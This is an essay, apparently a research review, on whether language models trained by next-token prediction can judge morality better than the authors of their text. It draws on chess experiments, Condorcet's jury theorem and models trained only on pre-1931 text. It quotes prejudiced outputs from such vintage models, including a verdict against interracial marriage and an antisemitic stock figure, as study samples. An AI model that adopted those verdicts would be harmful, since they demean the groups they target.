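A model can predict very well without learning the principle behind what it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model trained on orbits that, like Kepler, could predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers used an inductive bias probe to test whether it had also learned Newton's laws, which explain those paths. They gave the model a small amount of information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate toward Newton's forces. This one did not, and the force law the researchers recovered from its predictions was nonsensical.

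That model was trained on orbits, so the result doesn't show how much a large language model understands about ethics. It does refute the general claim that accurate prediction requires understanding the process behind the data. To run a similar probe for Bentham, researchers would describe a practice that the essay never mentions, remove the vocabulary that gives away the author, and test whether the model extends the principle as Bentham would have. In the same paper, models that did better on the probes also did better after further training on new tasks that relied on the same principles. The difference between accurate prediction and understanding could therefore matter to anyone building on what a base model has learned.

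Sutskever has since become more cautious on this point. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, he still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Sutskever compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career.

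Sutskever also mentioned a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage. The patient could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions seem to give people a sense of how well a course of action is going. Sutskever thought a model might acquire something similar from text, but he was not sure. If moral judgment depends on such a sense, a model could follow every step of Bentham's essay and still lack part of what led Bentham to write it. Sutskever made these remarks during a period of rapid progress, and they concern how models learn rather than which tasks they can do. They still weaken the inference that a model that predicts people well would also reason well where people have not.

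### What models know about individual authors

Current models can infer a good deal about who is writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether they could name an author from a single text. They identified the authors of scientific papers from topic keywords alone in 12% of cases, from the title and abstract in 53%, and from the full text in 76%, so they relied on much more than knowing who works on what. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates, and gave as its reason "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". The models could also name writers without the obvious clue of self-citations.

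Kulveit's argument about limited resources suggests that a model would learn little detail about individuals, so this result favors Yudkowsky, who had described identifying exactly who is speaking as a hard inference problem. But recognizing an author is easier than thinking like one. A reader can identify Bentham from one paragraph without knowing what he will argue in the next.

*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations for Psychological Human-Centered NLP* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) used models' internal activity to predict authors' emotional states and traits, including empathy and distress. A representation of the author as a whole was rarely the best predictor, but adding one improved predictions made from the text itself. Such traits are quite different from reasoning. A direct test would take an essay the model had never seen, cut it off before a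 decisive argument, and compare the model's probability for the real next argument with its probability for an equally fluent alternative. Bentham's essay is unsuitable for current models because its full text is online and they may have memorized it.

### Having the argument and answering with it

Even a model that passed such a test might not use Bentham's reasoning to answer a plain question. Suppose a model trained on the writing of the 1780s understands Bentham perfectly, and a user asks whether the law should hang men for sodomy. Nothing in the question points to Bentham, so the author mixture yields the common answer nearly every time. Yudkowsky's actress has the same problem, since her job is to repeat an error that she is intelligent enough to foresee.

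Christiano's distinction also matters here. If a model's reasoning consists largely of steps copied from people, letting it reason at length helps only if those steps are good. Asked to think carefully about sodomy, a model trained on the writing available in the 1780s might work through the reasons in Blackstone and Montesquieu, in order, and conclude that the act should be punished by hanging.

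Post-training can widen or narrow the gap between what a model represents and what it says. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies this gap in a different task, telling human writing from AI writing. Models are weak and biased judges of this when asked directly, and the paper finds that post-training changes how they read out what they represent. Similarly, a base model could learn a moral argument that the assistant built from it never uses.

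How much a developer could recover depends on how the model predicts the common answer. If it resembles the actress, it represents the standard reasons as bad and repeats them because the authors did, so further training might bring out the better judgment. If Kulveit is right that the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the process behind it, the model predicts the prejudice by reproducing prejudiced reasoning. Both models would give the same answer to the plain question, and their training losses could be identical.

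## Can a model judge better than every author it learned from?

In chess, researchers can check whether a model outplays the people it imitates, because a chess engine can score every move. Zhang and colleagues, whose Proposition 1 limits a model's random samples to its authors' mean score, used chess to test lower temperatures. They trained language models on the games of weak players, and two of the three models played better than any of the players they had learned from.

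### How imitating weak players produced a stronger one

The games, about a billion of them, were played in 2023 on Lichess, a free online chess site. A player's rating on the site estimates their strength from past results. Someone rated 1500 should score roughly 95% of the points against someone rated 1000. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The record included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

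At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the first two models both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded the ratings of the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Lowering the temperature helps because it works like a vote. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six bad ones. A player picked at random goes wrong three times in five, but no single bad move has more than 10% support, so the good move is the most popular. Now suppose that all of the 60% fall for the same trap:

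| Chance of playing the good move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors spread over six bad moves | 40% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Everyone who errs makes the same bad move | 40% | 31% | 2% |

The players are equally good in both rows. Strictly speaking, this is a plurality vote, since the winner needs more support than any rival but not more than half. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform its best author at some low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable answer. They also show that a model trained on a single author can outperform that author, if the author usually gives the best answer and otherwise errs at random. In that case, the vote is among the author's many attempts.

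To see where the improvement came from, they took 100 games that the weakest-trained model had played at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 alternatives drawn at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the chance of winning rose much more than average. This fits the way weak players lose, which is to play reasonably for a while and then blunder.

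Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less as the rating limit went up. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three collections of games, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful models also stopped at about the same level, so the third model's failure may partly reflect a small network's inability to get much beyond 1500 when playing without a board.

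The researchers found that low temperature removed errors. They say this is not evidence that a model can come up with solutions a human expert could not.

### Blunders from a network that registers the threat

A newer chess experiment bears on whether a model that predicts a common mistake also represents what is wrong with it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves given the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

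They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time regardless of the rating. Next they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns that activity into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activity at the highest rating. So, much like Yudkowsky's actress, Maia-2 had the information it needed to avoid most of these blunders while it was predicting them.

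That gives some hope of recovering good judgment from a model that gives common answers. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, so the result doesn't show what a network trained only on weak ones would represent. The recovery also depended on an engine to identify the best move in every position the researchers used. To retrain the last layer of a model built on 1840s text, a developer would already need to know which moral answers were correct.

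### Canceling errors, and Condorcet's theorem

Abreu and colleagues identify three ways a model can outperform all its sources: canceling the sources' errors, drawing on whichever source knows the subject, and combining facts that no single source has. They tested each with simulated authors writing about an invented world. They took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each author a mix of true and false facts. They made the false facts by swapping in another item of the same type, such as one country for another. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by these authors and had it complete sentences about the invented world.

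In the test of canceling errors, 100 authors each knew 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the authors' own. The arithmetic is the same as in the chess table. On a typical question, about 20 authors give the right answer and the other 80 give various wrong ones. If there are 40 plausible wrong answers, about two authors give each one, so the right answer is easily the most common.

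Many moral questions leave no room for errors to scatter. If the question is whether one person may own another, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then needs more than half the votes, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 describes what happens. Let n voters (an odd number) choose between two options, each with probability p of being right and each independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

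P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is 60%, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is 40%, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and with 1,001 voters the chance is less than one in a billion. A moral blind spot is the second case. A model trained on millions of authors and sampled near temperature zero is close to the limit of this process, so it would give the wrong answer practically every time.

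The weak point is Condorcet's assumption that voters judge independently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence or grew up with the same concepts. *Jury Theorems* describes a more realistic theorem in which voters do well on most questions but badly on some. As the group grows, its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which right and wrong are equally likely.

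Suppose each author is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of moral questions, and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are the society's blind spots. Each author is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote among 101 of them gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the blind spots wrong, for a total of about 80%. A benchmark that covered all the questions would show an improvement. On the blind spots, though, the chance of a right answer has fallen from 20% to almost zero, because the majority overrides the dissenters' correct answers along with the random mistakes.

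A little copying can make a majority vote no more accurate than a single voter. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. If the leader and the voters deciding alone are each right 60% of the time, a large enough crowd is almost always right as long as voters copy less than one time in six. Above that rate, the crowd is wrong whenever the leader is, so its accuracy drops to 60%. By Karge's formula, the correlation between any two votes at that threshold is only about 0.03. Writers who take their views of marriage or punishment from the same scripture or law book surely copy more often than one time in six.

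Taking the majority answer from several language models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions, out of 198, on which a whole panel of models agreed on an answer marked wrong. The researchers set two aside and traced the other four to shared conventions or rules of thumb, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole. More accurate models may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

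Condorcet's theorem also requires an answer that is correct independently of the vote, and some philosophers doubt that moral questions have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't require moral facts to exist apart from human beings, because a standard that a society had constructed before the vote would be enough. That seems right mathematically. But if the standard were simply whatever the society accepts, the society could not be wrong, and a model that returned its majority view would be correct by definition. Anyone who worries that models will repeat the moral errors of their time already assumes a different standard.

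Even a reliable vote might not entitle a developer to act on its result. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgments do not give an AI system's answers to controversial moral questions enough justification or political legitimacy, according to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a summary by their research group, MINT. They say the same of training with human feedback and of constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles.

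### Drawing on the authors who know the subject

A model can learn the right answer even when most authors don't know it, if the people who know a subject are the ones who write about it. To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented world into 5,000 subjects and had each author know more about some than others. Authors knew only 10% of all the facts in one version and 1% in another. With enough authors, the model still came close to perfect accuracy.

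The authors in this test were unusually disciplined. The researchers set the chance that an author would write down a fact at

α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the share of that subject the author knows and α is a setting between 0.8 and 1. At 0.8, the lowest value they tried, an author who knew everything about a subject wrote down every fact that came up, and an author who knew nothing about it wrote down one in five. At 1, the ignorant author wrote nothing at all. Accuracy rose steadily with α.

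There is some reason to think that people with better moral judgment write more about the questions they judge well. People who object to a practice write pamphlets and books about it, while those who accept it seldom argue for it. Text about whether it is wrong to eat animals comes largely from people who have thought about the matter, many of whom have doubts, while text about how long to roast a leg of lamb comes from cooks. A model asked the moral question directly would therefore draw on a different and possibly better group of authors than one asked for a recipe.

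However, people write about a moral question because they care about it, and caring about it doesn't make them right. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists wrote at great length about who should be allowed to have children, while people without strong views on heredity wrote very little. Objectors also provoke replies. As abolitionism grew in the United States, defenders of slavery who had once called it a necessary evil began to publish long arguments that it was a positive good. Objectors may therefore write more than defenders only for a short time. There is hardly any moral writing about a practice to draw on before someone objects to it, and defenders start writing too once the objection becomes a public threat.

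Lawyers also differ from moralists in being tested by results. A lawyer who keeps misreading the law loses cases, and a doctor whose treatments fail loses patients, so in those fields results as well as readers' opinions help decide who gets to write as an authority. A bishop or a newspaper editor who defends a widely accepted wrong doesn't lose readers over it, because the readers accept it too. All of this makes it doubtful that expertise and output go together in morality as they did in the simulation, though how often they do is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between practices.

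### Combining what no single author knew

A model has to combine what different authors knew to reach a conclusion that nobody in the training text has reached, because neither a vote nor a specialist can supply one. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that chain two facts, like asking for the capital of the country where a certain person was born. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on all the single facts. To teach it the format, they also trained it on 80,000 chained questions whose two facts both lay within one author's subject. Then they asked it chained questions whose facts came from different authors' subjects.

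The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It knew nearly all the single facts, so its failures came from not combining them. Stating the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%. The researchers point out that writing out that fact makes the task easier, because the model then only has to draw on whoever knows each step. The model was tiny by current standards, and today's systems routinely write out long chains of reasoning, so the low scores don't show what those systems can do.

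A moral example might start from the principle in the Declaration of Independence that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, which American writers of the 1840s overwhelmingly accepted. The men who wrote the Declaration did not have women in mind. But law reports and tax rolls of the time, written mostly by people with no interest in reform, showed that women paid taxes and went to prison under laws they had no part in making. Women were therefore among the governed, and if the principle holds, no government could justly rule them without their consent. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, drew this conclusion in a declaration that copied the wording of the original and inserted "and women" after "all men". A few writers had already argued for women's political rights, but a model could in principle have reached the conclusion from the two premises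 without reading them.

This kind of reasoning can reach a conclusion that no author holds, which makes it the most promising way for a model to correct a blind spot its authors share. But moral questions differ from the chained questions in the experiment, which never appeared in the training text, so nothing there contradicted the right answer. In a collection of writing from the 1840s, authors state many times that women should not vote. A model trained to predict that collection learns this answer along with the premises that undermine it, and the training loss rewards it for giving the stated answer when asked. Models trained only on old text can help test whether a model ever answers from the premises instead.

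The answer could depend heavily on whether someone asks about the conclusion or its premises. Suppose 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time about the principle, 60% of the time about whether women are among the governed, and 40% of the time about whether women should vote. A majority vote on the last question is right about 2% of the time. Separate votes on the two premises are both right about 96% of the time, and the right conclusion follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures, and notes that the better choice depends on where the voters are more competent. If voters have a blind spot only about the conclusion, the premise-based procedure still works. But people usually protect a conclusion by adjusting the premises. A reader of the 1840s could reply that "the governed" meant heads of households, who voted on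 behalf of their wives and daughters.

Logic also doesn't determine which belief to give up. The principle, the fact about women and the denial of the vote are inconsistent, but a writer could restore consistency by dropping the principle. Sometimes a principle should be dropped. Bentham, for example, argued against a principle of concern for population by pointing out that it would justify roasting monks alive. A model that always trusted the principle would have accepted that conclusion. People normally test their principles against their reactions to particular cases, but in a blind spot those reactions are wrong. Abreu and colleagues didn't face this problem, because every fact in their true database really was true.

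### Why machine-checked proofs do not settle the question

Language models have done things in mathematics that no author of their training text had done. An early example came from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program that scores its attempts. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reports that FunSearch found a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, where a cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line. The largest one known before had 496 points. A system that began by predicting human text can therefore go beyond what humans have written.

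It doesn't follow that such a system can go beyond its authors in moral judgment, because its success depends heavily on the checking. Suppose a model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and one attempt in a thousand is correct. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof, and the checker will find it, so the system can output a correct proof even though the model rarely writes one. A developer can also reward the model for each proof that passes, which makes correct proofs more common in later attempts. Proposition 1 rules out none of this, since it concerns a single random answer from a model trained only on prediction.

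Suppose the same model, asked about a practice that everyone accepts, explains what is wrong with it once in every thousand answers. Ten thousand answers will contain about ten such explanations, but no program can pick them out, and taking the most common answer would discard them. The Colombian law questions show the same problem on a small scale. For nearly every question, at least one model had the right answer, but no rule for combining the models' answers could find it without the answer key.

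Given a formal version of the Seneca Falls argument, Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. It could also expose a contradiction between two things an author believes. But it could not confirm the premise that governments need the consent of the governed, and a carefully stated defense of slavery, starting from the premise that only some people have rights, would pass the same check. A developer who wants to reward better moral answers therefore has to use somebody's judgment instead. If that person shares the blind spot, the training will make the one answer in a thousand even rarer.

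## What moral views do models trained only on old text express?

Later generations can often recognize a model's moral blind spots when people who share those blind spots can't. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriages between Black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved, compared with 94% in 2021. If a model trained only on text from before 1931 defended such marriages, with no hint from the prompt, that would be strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction limits models to average human moral views.

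The AI researcher Owain Evans named models trained only on old text "vintage models". In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, he proposed using them to test forecasting and invention. For example, a model trained on text up to 1989 could be tested on whether it can come up with the web. He did not propose testing for moral discoveries, but the same method applies, because the model can't have copied its answers from text written after its training data ends.

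### A model of 1930, more or less

The best-known vintage model is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

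Some later text got into the training data anyway, because archives misdate documents and old books carry modern introductions and footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern models also helped post-train talkie. Levine and colleagues first turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into question-and-answer examples. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie to get higher grades. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that using modern models this way inevitably gives talkie some anachronistic habits.

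Contamination from modern text and modern graders could make talkie's moral answers more modern, but is unlikely to make them more old-fashioned. It would therefore weaken evidence that talkie had escaped a blind spot of its time much more than evidence that talkie shared it.

The date in the name is also misleading. The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release and wrote about it in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). He asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer named Buchanan as the president and Lincoln as the next. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, made the chat version more Victorian, while the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. An old-fashioned answer from talkie may therefore reflect the 1860s rather than 1930.

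### Twelve moral questions

The most direct evidence on talkie's moral views comes from the preparations for an experiment on people, when Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had to find out how talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each answered a set of moral questions. In the experiment, reported in *Time Machine Experiments*, 240 participants talked with one of the two models. Those who talked with talkie became less inclined to think that people a century ago cared more about being good.

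They took eight questions from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that began in 1972. Each had to make sense to a reader in 1930 and ask for a moral judgment rather than a fact. The topics were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
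- interracial marriage
- the death penalty, euthanasia, spanking, and police permits for buying guns

The researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence that stopped just before the verdict and contained no moral words. For example, a 1969 poll had asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. The rewritten version named the act and ended at "is". The model supplied a one-word judgment. The researchers then gave that word back to the model and asked for the reason in at most twelve words. They sampled 25 answers per question at temperature 1.

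On interracial marriage, the answer chosen to represent talkie was that it is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On spanking a child who misbehaves, it was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". But talkie's answers were divided on two questions, spanking and euthanasia, so the quoted answer on spanking represents only one side of what the model produced. A model that draws on different authors at different times, instead of blending them, would be likely to give divided answers.

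GPT-5.5 took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the twelve questions. The choice of questions accounts for some of this disagreement, because the researchers had looked for the General Social Survey items on which American opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 answers until the researchers required it to choose. The two models differ in size and post-training as well as in the age of their training text.

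The researchers also compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available poll for each of the eight Gallup questions, and five matched. Abortion was a poor comparison because the 1962 poll was about a particular case, and without it five of seven matched. Neither figure is strong evidence, because a model that chose sides by flipping a coin would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time.

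Yakura and colleagues regard the match as evidence about the model's "voice" and warn against treating it as a test against 1930s opinion. Most of these topics have no poll that early, and the earliest polls date from as late as 1969. Mismatches are just as hard to interpret. Talkie could differ from a 1969 majority because it reflects the views of 1930, or those of 1860.

A less formal observation from the same study may matter more. Participants who talked freely with talkie about the rights of women, racial minorities and homosexuals often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not for particular groups. The reformers at Seneca Falls attacked the same kind of inconsistency. Talkie apparently learned both the principle and its selective application from its training text.

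### Prejudice in other historical models

Other vintage models show the same tendency. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. A team in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs*, an essay on the project by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports that models of this kind reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models told to role-play, but it gives no figures. Because the family has several cutoffs, researchers could use it to test whether a model's judgment of a practice changes before or after most writers changed theirs.

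Among these projects, only *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measures how often prejudice appears. Kocur trained small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on Polish text published from 1800 to 1918. Given the period heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a mid-sized model continued with a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Kocur then gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Of the continuations, 320 (about 12%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced.

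That comes to about 1% of all the neutral continuations, although three cases are far too few for a precise estimate. The author mixture predicts this contrast with the first prompt, because people who wrote under the heading "The Jewish question" presumably thought of Jews as a problem more often than people who wrote about the weather or the price of grain.

Leaks of later text matter more for a test of moral insight than for these tests of prejudice. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to prevent leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They limited its post-training answers to words found in a passage from before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Even so, the model knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced the leak to a serial that began before 1913 and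 continued after it, but that the library had cataloged under its first year. They point out that leaked social values would be harder to catch than leaked facts. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act may well contain arguments for it, and a model could repeat those arguments without giving a date.

*ProgressGym*, from 2024, goes further back, but all 18 of its models have this problem. They are versions of Meta's Llama 3, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, trained further on text from that century. Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern writing, so a 15th-century model that condemned serfdom would tell us very little about the views of a model trained only on old text.

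The project's more useful contribution is a prediction task. An algorithm receives information about people's values century by century, and scores higher the closer its values come to those of later centuries. This tests whether the direction of moral change is predictable, not whether a model can express moral views that differ from those of its time. The scoring also treats later values as better by definition. That gives the right result for the abolition of slavery, but the wrong one for laws requiring the sterilization of people judged "unfit", which were the newer idea in the 1920s.

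### Answering as someone in particular

All of these results concern what a model writes when it isn't told whom to write as. The training text also includes dissenters, sometimes many. *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that slavery was never generally accepted at any time in modern history, and that the slaveholders who signed the Declaration of Independence are condemned by their own words. If so, a model trained on text from their century has plenty of antislavery writing to draw on, provided it can distinguish between kinds of authors.

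Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built *Chronologic* to test whether models can answer from a specified historical point of view. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and each describes who should be answering. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as judged by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 report by the colonial government, credits Macaulay. To answer correctly, a model has to give the view of a critic instead of the official one.

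Talkie did best among the open models when the researchers measured which answer a model found most probable. But on questions that call for a passage in a particular voice, even its base version picked the right answer only 24.9% of the time. When models wrote their own answers, the gap was much larger:

| Model | Score for writing in a given voice |
| --- | --- |
| talkie-1930, base | 12.6 |
| talkie-1930, post-trained | 32.9 |
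| GPT-5.4, with the wrong description | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |

Real passages from the period average 90 on this scale. GPT-5.4's score drops when it is given the wrong description, which shows that a capable model uses information about the speaker. Talkie uses that information much less well, even though a much larger share of its training text comes from the period. As Underwood and colleagues note, training a model only on old text doesn't guarantee that it will understand the differences within that text. If talkie gave a muddled answer when asked for a reformer's attack on the marriage laws, the cause might be poor writing ability, and the arguments could still be somewhere in its weights.

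When modern models portray the past, they exaggerate how it differs from the present, for instance by making female characters too pious. A current chatbot playing a person from 1930 could easily be more prejudiced than real people were then, so it can't substitute for a model trained only on old text.

### How much these answers prove

Talkie's answer on interracial marriage is what we would expect if next-token prediction limited models to average human moral views, and no model trained only on old text has yet produced a clear counterexample. This is evidence about the answers these models give by default, but much weaker evidence about what prediction can achieve, because of the model used, the text it was trained on and the way the researchers questioned it.

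Talkie is a weak model by current standards. Luo and colleagues gave it a common-sense test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and it scored 49.8%. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%. After post-training, talkie could correctly explain and date only about a third of the pre-1930 events that a modern model knew from a list. Part of the reason is that software transcribed its training text from scanned pages. Levine's team found that models trained on raw software transcriptions learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%.

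Nobody would expect GPT-2 to work out a moral argument that most of the people who wrote its training text had missed. A larger vintage model might do no better, but we can't infer that from talkie's failure. Talkie's makers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a fairer test.

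The people who got published were also an unrepresentative group. Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about their profession, age and home. The people they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often from London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". Yakura's team similarly notes that archives hold far more material from literate and well-connected people than from everyone else.

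The cap claim is about authors, so polls are the wrong comparison. A better one is the opinions in the training text. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) infer from writers' word use how moral feeling about slavery and democracy shifted over the centuries. A similar analysis of talkie's training text, if it separated moral judgments from mere mentions, would show whether the model's answers match, lag behind or run ahead of the opinions in that text.

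The biggest limitation is that Talkie had to give a one-word verdict before giving its reason, so the reasoning could not change the verdict. This format suited an experiment in which people had to guess the answers, but it is close to the worst one for testing whether a model can reason from principles that the writers of its training text accepted to a conclusion they rejected. Abreu and colleagues' small model was far better at combining facts when it could write out the intermediate step.

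Twenty-five answers are also too few to reliably detect a rare dissenting view. If one author in a hundred defended interracial marriage and the model matched that share, 25 answers would include at least one such defense only about 22% of the time.

### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have asked a model trained only on old text to find the wrongs of its own time, or to argue against them as a reformer. The closest test is for current models. The LessWrong post *token and taboo* describes a prompt that checks whether a model can identify taboos that might be worth questioning, such as the taboo in 1850 America on saying that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. This test would work better on a model trained only on text from the time of the taboo or earlier.

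The researchers would start with a list of practices that most published writers before 1931 accepted and that nearly everyone now condemns, such as the marriage laws and prison sentences for homosexuality. Abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty would have to stay off the list, because people still disagree about them. The list should also include causes that reformers of the time championed and later generations rejected, such as compulsory sterilization, which many progressives supported and the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927. Without such cases, a model that had merely learned to sound like a reformer would score highly.

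The main prompt must not name a practice. It could ask which customs that respectable people now accept will make their grandchildren ashamed, and let the model reason at length before answering. A thousand answers would be enough. If 1% of the writers in the training data condemned the marriage laws, about ten answers should do so by imitation alone, and fifty would be a clear improvement. The researchers could then name a practice and ask for the best case against it, though a persuasive answer would show only that the model can represent the argument. A third version could use the approach of the participants who caught talkie contradicting itself, asking first what makes a law just, then what the marriage laws do, and only then for a verdict.

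Talkie has a control, a "modern twin" with the same design that its makers trained on recent web text. The twin's training data includes a great deal of writing that condemns those laws. If even the twin couldn't name them when asked about the wrongs of 1930, the task would be too hard for models of this size, and talkie's failure wouldn't be evidence about the effect of training on old text.

If talkie passed the test, researchers would have to find out how. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that researchers could study the influence of a group of writers by training models further with and without their works. Further training would not be enough for talkie, because its original training data already includes writing by the reformers of its day. Researchers would have to remove that writing, and the reformers' opponents'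 quotations from it, and train a new model from scratch.

If the retrained model no longer objected to the marriage laws, talkie had probably learned its objection from a minority of the writers it had read. That would still refute the claim that next-token prediction limits models to average human moral views. If the retrained model still objected, and a search found no leaks in its training data, it would have reached a moral conclusion that the writers' principles supported but none of them had written down.

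## Are the moral views of today's models average?

Researchers can't score current models' moral answers with hindsight, but they can measure how closely the answers agree with the public's. Agreement doesn't measure quality, because where the public is wrong, a model that disagrees could be right, or wrong in some other way. But if next-token prediction limited models to average moral views, and post-training did little to change those views, we would expect current models to answer roughly as most people do.

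### Ratings that track the human average

An early result seemed to show that models' moral views are average. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from psychology experiments, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That correlation is limited evidence of agreement because the scenarios varied so much in severity that any rater who can tell violence from rudeness would get a high one. Correlation also ignores how extreme the ratings are, so a model that doubled every human rating would still have a correlation of 1.

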